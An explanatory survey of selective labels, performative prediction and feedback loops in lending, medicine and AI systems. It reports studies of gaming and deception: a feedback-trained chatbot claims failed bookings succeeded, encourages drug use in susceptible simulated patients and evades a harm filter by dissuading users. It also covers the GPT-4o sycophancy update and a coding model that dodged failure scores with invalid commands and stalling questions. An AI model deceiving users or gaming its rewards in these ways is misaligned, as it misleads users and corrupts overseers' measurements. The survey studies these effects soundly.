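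Researchers can also test a model on cases handled by lenient decision-makers, as in the contraction method. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used a similar approach to study bail. Dobbie and colleagues adapted it to lending. They took the loans approved by the most lenient examiners and removed those that a model rated least profitable. They estimate that the lender would have earned about 61% more per applicant if the model had made the marginal decisions.

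These estimates cover only applicants about whom decision-makers disagree. Examiners could not approve anyone below the lender's minimum credit score, for example, so the study provides no evidence about those people.

The natural experiment also ends when one model replaces the examiners, because every applicant then faces the same threshold. The old records remain useful for a while but go out of date. The bank could recreate the experiment by randomising, with each applicant assigned at random to a strict or a lenient threshold.

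A hospital that uses a single threshold to decide whom to treat records outcomes for patients on both sides of it. Comparing patients just above and just below the threshold can show the effect of treatment for those patients. A lender can't do this for repayment because it has no outcomes for applicants below its threshold.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

If a hospital treats high-risk patients, its records show their outcomes with treatment but not what would have happened without it. One solution is prediction under intervention, in which the model states the treatment it assumes. For example, it might estimate

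P(Y = 1 | X, do(A = 0)),

the risk of shock for a patient with features X if staff give no extra treatment. The term do(A = 0) means that someone sets the treatment to "none" for all such patients, not only for those whom doctors chose to leave untreated.

A warning system may instead need the risk under ordinary care without a score, which a holdout set measures. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, call this the baseline prediction. They treat deployment as a "causal domain shift", in which the settings with and without the system are two domains and a hospital has to use outcomes from one to estimate risk in the other.

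Their example has three periods. In the first, nobody uses a model, and about half of the cases have a bad outcome. In the second, staff act on every case with a predicted risk above 50%. This removes the risk completely, and the average rate falls to about 1 in 33. Naive retraining then undoes the gain, as in the earlier threshold example, and in the third period the rate rises by about 47 percentage points, almost back to where it started. (The paper's printed formula would give a rate of about 22% in the second period, so the simulation apparently used a steeper risk curve.)

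Boeken and colleagues prove that features and outcomes from the second period alone can't reveal the baseline risk, however many records there are. The hospital also needs to record how the system affects outcomes, which usually means recording the treatment. If a stands for each possible treatment, the baseline risk is

the sum over a of P(A = a | X, no score) × P(Y = 1 | X, A = a).

Suppose that one kind of patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it. Staff who see the score treat 75% of these patients, so the hospital records a risk of 20%, and naive retraining would reproduce that figure. Without the score, staff would treat only 25% of them. The baseline risk is therefore

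0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40%.

To find out how staff would act without the score, the hospital can ask doctors to write down their intended treatment before they see the score. No patient has to go without a warning, which is a major advantage over a holdout set.

The method can still fail if doctors act on signs they don't record or if the records lack overlap, as in the aspirin example.

Boeken and colleagues' own example violates the overlap condition. In the second period, staff act on every case above the threshold, so the records contain no untreated cases above it. The correction recovers the baseline risk only because the curve fitted to lower-risk cases happens to hold for higher-risk ones too.

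### Testing a model for a new hospital

A hospital may want to know how accurate a model would be for its own patients before it adopts the model. It may have to rely on records from another hospital whose patients are different and whose doctors tested only some of them. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems together. In the simplest version, the model's expected error at the new hospital is the average, over the old hospital's patients, of

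w(X) × D × L / π(X).

Here w(X) is how many times as common patients with characteristics X are at the new hospital as at the old one, and π(X) is the chance that the old hospital tested such a patient. D is 1 if the patient was tested and 0 otherwise, and L is the model's error for that patient. If one kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital and had a 25% chance of being tested at the old one, each tested patient of that kind counts as eight. The full method combines these weights with predicted errors, as a doubly robust estimate does.

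The correction rests on four assumptions:

- The old hospital's decision to test depended only on recorded features.
- Patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of a test at the old hospital.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the old one.

Ulichney and Coston tested the method with eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. They first combined real patients' features with simulated outcomes and testing, so they knew the model's true error. At three hospitals whose patients differed from the original hospital's in age or ethnicity, their method had the least bias. Correcting only for the difference in patients overestimated the model's error, and the overestimate grew as testing depended more on patients' features. Correcting only for selective testing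 worked when the patients were similar to the original hospital's, but not at these three hospitals. The method's advantage was smaller once random error was included. One of the single corrections then did about as well at two of the three hospitals, and the results for the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

They then used real laboratory results, which existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. At two hospitals, the uncorrected estimate of the model's error for BNP, a blood marker of heart problems, was much lower than the fully corrected estimate. Nobody knows what results the untested patients would have had, so we can't tell from this comparison which estimate was right.

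In further simulations, every method became biased when an unrecorded factor affected both testing and outcomes, or when patients with the same features had different risks in the two places. Deploying the model can cause the second problem, because patients' risks change if staff at the new hospital act on the scores. The method therefore estimates the model's accuracy before staff respond to it.

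### Bounds that assume little

A bank that doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate the range of results consistent with its records. Suppose that it approves a share q of applicants, and a share r of those approved repay. The repayment rate among all applicants must then lie between

qr and qr + (1 − q).

The lower bound assumes that every refused applicant would default, and the upper bound that every one would repay. In the earlier example, the bank approved 500 of 1,000 applicants, and 475 repaid, so the overall repayment rate could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%. The true rate was 85%, but the bank can't narrow the range from its records. The width of the range equals the share of applicants refused, 1 − q, so for a group the bank never approves, the range runs from 0 to 100%.

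When cases are assigned to decision-makers at random, combining their records can narrow the bounds. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives an example with three clinicians, whose records put the probability of survival under a treatment at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If all three have the same mix of patients, the true probability must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Both limits come from the two wider ranges, so even less precise records can help. But if every lender refuses a group, each lender's range for that group's probability of repayment is 0 to 1, and combining the ranges doesn't help.

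A bank can also assume a limit on how much refused applicants differ from approved ones with the same record. Suppose it approves 60% of applicants with a given record, and 90% of those approved repay. Without further assumptions, the repayment rate for all applicants with that record is between 54% and 94%. If the bank assumes that between 70% and 90% of the refused applicants would repay, the range narrows to between 82% and 90%. With a break-even rate of 80%, approving all applicants with that record would then be profitable on average.

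*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops ways to estimate such bounds for predictions and for measures of a model's performance. In data from a large Australian financial institution, changing the assumption about unrecorded factors meaningfully changed the predicted risks of default. It also changed how credit scores appeared to perform for different social groups, so a bank that reports a single figure leaves out this uncertainty.

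Some decisions can be settled even when the bounds are wide. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between a decision rule's accuracy for two groups and the gap between their approval rates. Sometimes they can prove from the records that the current rule is inefficient, whatever the missing outcomes are. They then construct an alternative that makes fewer errors for both groups without widening the gap. They need the missing-at-random condition and overlap to locate the best possible trade-offs exactly.

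### Groups that nobody has approved

Without overlap, the methods fail in different ways.

| Method | Result for a kind of applicant nobody has approved |
|---|---|
| Reweighting or matching | No estimate, because there are no similar approved applicants |
| Reject inference | A guess from other kinds of applicant or from an earlier score |
| Lenient and strict decision-makers | No estimate, because nobody was lenient enough |
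| Causal correction, where the treatment is a loan | A guess that depends on the fitted model |
| Bounds without further assumptions | A range from 0 to 100% |

Reject inference and causal correction can be the most misleading, because they produce a precise number even where there is no data. Suppose a bank lends only to people with credit scores of 700 or more, and that repayment is 95% at a score of 800, 90% at 750 and 85% at 700. A straight line through these points predicts 80% at 650. But the actual rate at 650 could be 85% or 60%, and the bank's records would be the same.

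Assumptions can narrow the possibilities, as in the robust retraining method of Valdrighi and colleagues, but the bank can't use its own records to check those assumptions for scores below 700. Records from another lender that approved people with scores near 650 would help, provided its applicants and loan terms were similar.

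## Can a continually updated model learn to steer the people it predicts?

A news site can judge its recommender by how accurately it predicts which article each reader will click. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. For example, if football fans click predictably and other readers don't, accuracy rises when the other readers leave. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever developers update a system on outcomes that the system has influenced.

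Exploration can add to the risk, because it shows a system what its actions cause, and steering people depends on that knowledge. A site that varies its recommendations to learn what readers like may also learn which articles turn occasional readers into predictable ones.

### Training that rewards steering by accident

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning algorithm will exploit this opportunity. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change an algorithm causes in its own input data, much like policy-induced drift. The shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents collisions. An incentive to cause it is "hidden" if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist. For instance, a recommender that learns only from the next click does not account for how today's article affects who visits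 next month.

In their first test, an algorithm repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round. If each number normally has a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its error from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the first number's error from the next round on, so the total falls to about 1.25.

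An ordinary algorithm, which adjusts its predictions to reduce the current error, kept predicting close to zero. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of the algorithm and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. A copy that happens to predict above 0.5 soon has a lower error than the others, so the outer loop duplicates it. Large populations often ended up steering, although the measure of success stayed the same.

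In a second test, the algorithm chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward, while cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. An algorithm that maximises only its current reward should always defect, but the outer loop again led to cooperation. Even without an outer loop, an ε-greedy learner mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs from a particular starting point. Because it usually repeated its last action, it attributed the rewards from its previous cooperation to its current cooperation.

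Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user. Showing an article increased the user's interest in similar articles, and users who liked the top article visited more often. With an outer loop that selected for accuracy, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. The extra steering appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers built the users' responses into the simulation, so it shows that the training method can increase steering but doesn't measure how much real recommenders steer their users.

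A proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the copies through separate environments. When a copy makes the next round easier, a different copy benefits, so the outer loop is less likely to favour the first one. This reduced steering to nearly the ordinary level in the two simple tests. It failed in the news simulation, where the audiences became less alike and the best recommendations probably differed between them.

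A company can create an outer loop without a special algorithm. If its staff compare several versions of a model, keep the one whose users return most often, and build the next version from it, they may select for steering even if they train each version only on single answers.

### How far can a firm move its users?

Steering pays only if people respond to it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much a firm could change its users' data. If z(u) is user u's data now and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, performative power is

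P = the maximum over f of the average over u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)].

Suppose a video platform could adopt either of two new ranking rules. One would change the time each viewer spends on political videos by an average of 3 minutes a day, and the other by 12 minutes. The platform's power over this behaviour is the larger figure, 12 minutes. A researcher who tests only the first rule learns that the power is at least 3 minutes.

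The paper distinguishes learning, which fits a model to existing data, from steering, which looks for a performatively optimal model, the one with the lowest loss on the data it will produce. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can lower the firm's loss by at most 4LP compared with learning, where L is the most that the loss can change when a record changes by 1. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, the loss falls by at most 0.04. To find that improvement, the firm would need randomised experiments, A/B tests or an explicit model of how people respond.

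In their theoretical market, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can treat each user differently, while two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none. Outsiders can also use randomisation to measure power. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranges search results to imitate changes to the search algorithm and measure their effect on web traffic. Performative power describes only the size of the change a firm can cause, so a firm that greatly helps its users also has a lot of it.

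### Chatbots trained on simulated users

A chatbot can get better ratings by giving better answers or by telling people what they want to hear. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest version. Other language models simulated the users.

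The model had safety training, and at first it almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use in simulated therapy patients who rated such answers highly. In another test, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

The harmful behaviour persisted when only 2% of the simulated therapy patients rewarded it. The model picked up clues about these patients from their background information, encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earned the highest total rating. It also made the problem hard to find, because a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would, on average, see only one with a susceptible patient. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

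Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of booking, which the second model was less likely to catch.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and instructed some of them to reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows how training on such ratings can affect a model, but not how many real people would give them.

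### An update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with the user). The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

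OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. According to the news site The Decoder, the *New York Times* reported that one version won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned about it.

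An A/B test can accurately measure which version users prefer and still favour the wrong one, because users do not always prefer the version that benefits them most. Exploration would only have helped OpenAI find the most popular version faster. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

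This case is evidence that a company can deploy a model that pleases people too much. It is weaker evidence of steering, because OpenAI did not report that the model changed what users wanted or targeted susceptible users.

### Do ratings create flattery or amplify it?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that rewards the answers people prefer. In its idealised form, this training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose that a user states a false belief and the original model agrees with it 40% of the time. If agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0 and β is 1, the new rate of agreement is

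0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6) = 64%.

With β = 2, the agreement rate is 83%. If correction had earned the higher reward, agreement would have fallen. The paper proposes subtracting just enough from the reward for agreeing to stop agreement from rising. In this example, a penalty of 1 keeps the rate at 40%.

The formula also implies that the training cannot amplify a tendency to agree with false beliefs in a model that never does so. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this, from tests of three openly documented models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But the models' developers used prepared sets of preferred and rejected answers, so the study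 does not test repeated retraining on ratings from a model's own users.

Real users' ratings can reward harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for answers that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as confirming that the user was a victim of persecution. Severe cases most often involved distorted beliefs, and these occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Users chose which conversations to rate, and the study did not retrain a model on the results, so it shows that an incentive to give such answers exists but not that Claude learned to exploit it.

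### Retraining every five hours

Some companies now update language models almost continually. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

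The model also learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands. Cursor at first discarded examples that contained an invalid command, and the model began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. This was a selective labels problem in which the model's own actions determined which failures went unrecorded. Cursor fixed it by counting invalid commands as failures.

The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Both problems occurred in a live product, but in each case the model had learned to avoid bad scores, not to change users' beliefs. Cursor could also see both problems in records it already kept, whereas a gradual change in what users want might not be visible there.

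### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Randomisation can remove one incentive to steer. Suppose a sound bank has a 5% chance of failing, but a published forecast of 99% would start a run and raise the chance to 99%. A forecaster scored on what happens after publication has an expected squared error of 0.0475 for an honest forecast of 5% and 0.0099 for the self-fulfilling forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle" to prevent this. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. On randomly chosen occasions, called erasure events, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone and later scores it against what happened. On all other occasions people read the answer, but it receives no score. If q is the chance of erasure, the expected penalty is

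q × E[error of the forecast when nobody reads it].

The effect of reading the forecast does not appear in this formula, so the oracle gains nothing by causing a run. When nobody reads the forecast, the bank still has a 5% chance of failing, and a forecast of 99% has an expected error of 0.93. The erasure events are a kind of holdout set, but they are meant to remove an incentive as well as supply unbiased data.

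People must do without the erased forecasts, and if they erase one in 100, they get only ten scores from 1,000 questions. The answers they read predict what would happen if nobody read them, so they can serve as warnings but don't show how events will turn out once people respond. Someone must also be able to check the outcome after an erasure. To score a forecast about whether a medical treatment will work, for example, doctors have to try the treatment without seeing the forecast. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict the effects of the second one's answer.

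*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which answers are erased only inside the world model the system uses for planning. People could then read every answer, but they would have to trust that model to predict correctly what happens when nobody reads one.

The incentive can return if developers compare several oracles by what happened after people read their answers, because that comparison is another outer loop. The method also can't use a chatbot user's own rating, since the user has to read an answer to rate it. Paid raters are a partial alternative. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater, so it can't target that person's weaknesses.

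### Giving every action a chance

A decision market pays experts to forecast the result of each possible action, and a decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose an action. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%.

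Suppose the market pays $1,000 times the reduction in squared error. If the expert honestly raises A's figure to 70%, the manager still hires B, so nobody can check the forecast for A and the expert earns nothing. But if the expert also lowers B's figure to 65%, the manager hires A. The expert then expects to earn $10 for the better forecast of A and loses nothing for the false forecast of B, because nobody can check it.

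The solution is to give both developers some chance of being hired and divide each payment by that chance, as in inverse-propensity weighting. If d_a is the chance of action a and s_a is the ordinary payment for a forecast about it, the expected total is

the sum over a of d_a × E[s_a] / d_a = the sum over a of E[s_a].

The chances cancel, so the expert can't gain by influencing the decision. The expert can expect to earn $10 by forecasting honestly, but the false forecast for B reduces this by $22.50, to an expected loss of $12.50.

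Chen and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make honesty an expert's only best choice unless every action has a positive chance of being taken. If the manager will never hire A, the forecast for A doesn't affect the expert's expected payment. An expert who believes A has a 70% chance of finishing on time can then report 20% and expect the same payment.

The manager must therefore sometimes hire the developer who looks worse, and the experts must believe this will happen. Chen and colleagues doubt that a real manager could convince them. Making a bad hire less likely also increases the amounts experts can gain or lose. With a 1% chance of hiring A, an honest expert would receive $7,000 if A were hired and finished on time, but would owe $13,000 if A finished late. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) identifies the same problems and looks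 for a way to avoid random decisions. The guarantee also assumes that experts care only about their payment from the market, so it may not stop a friend of developer A from lying to get A the job.
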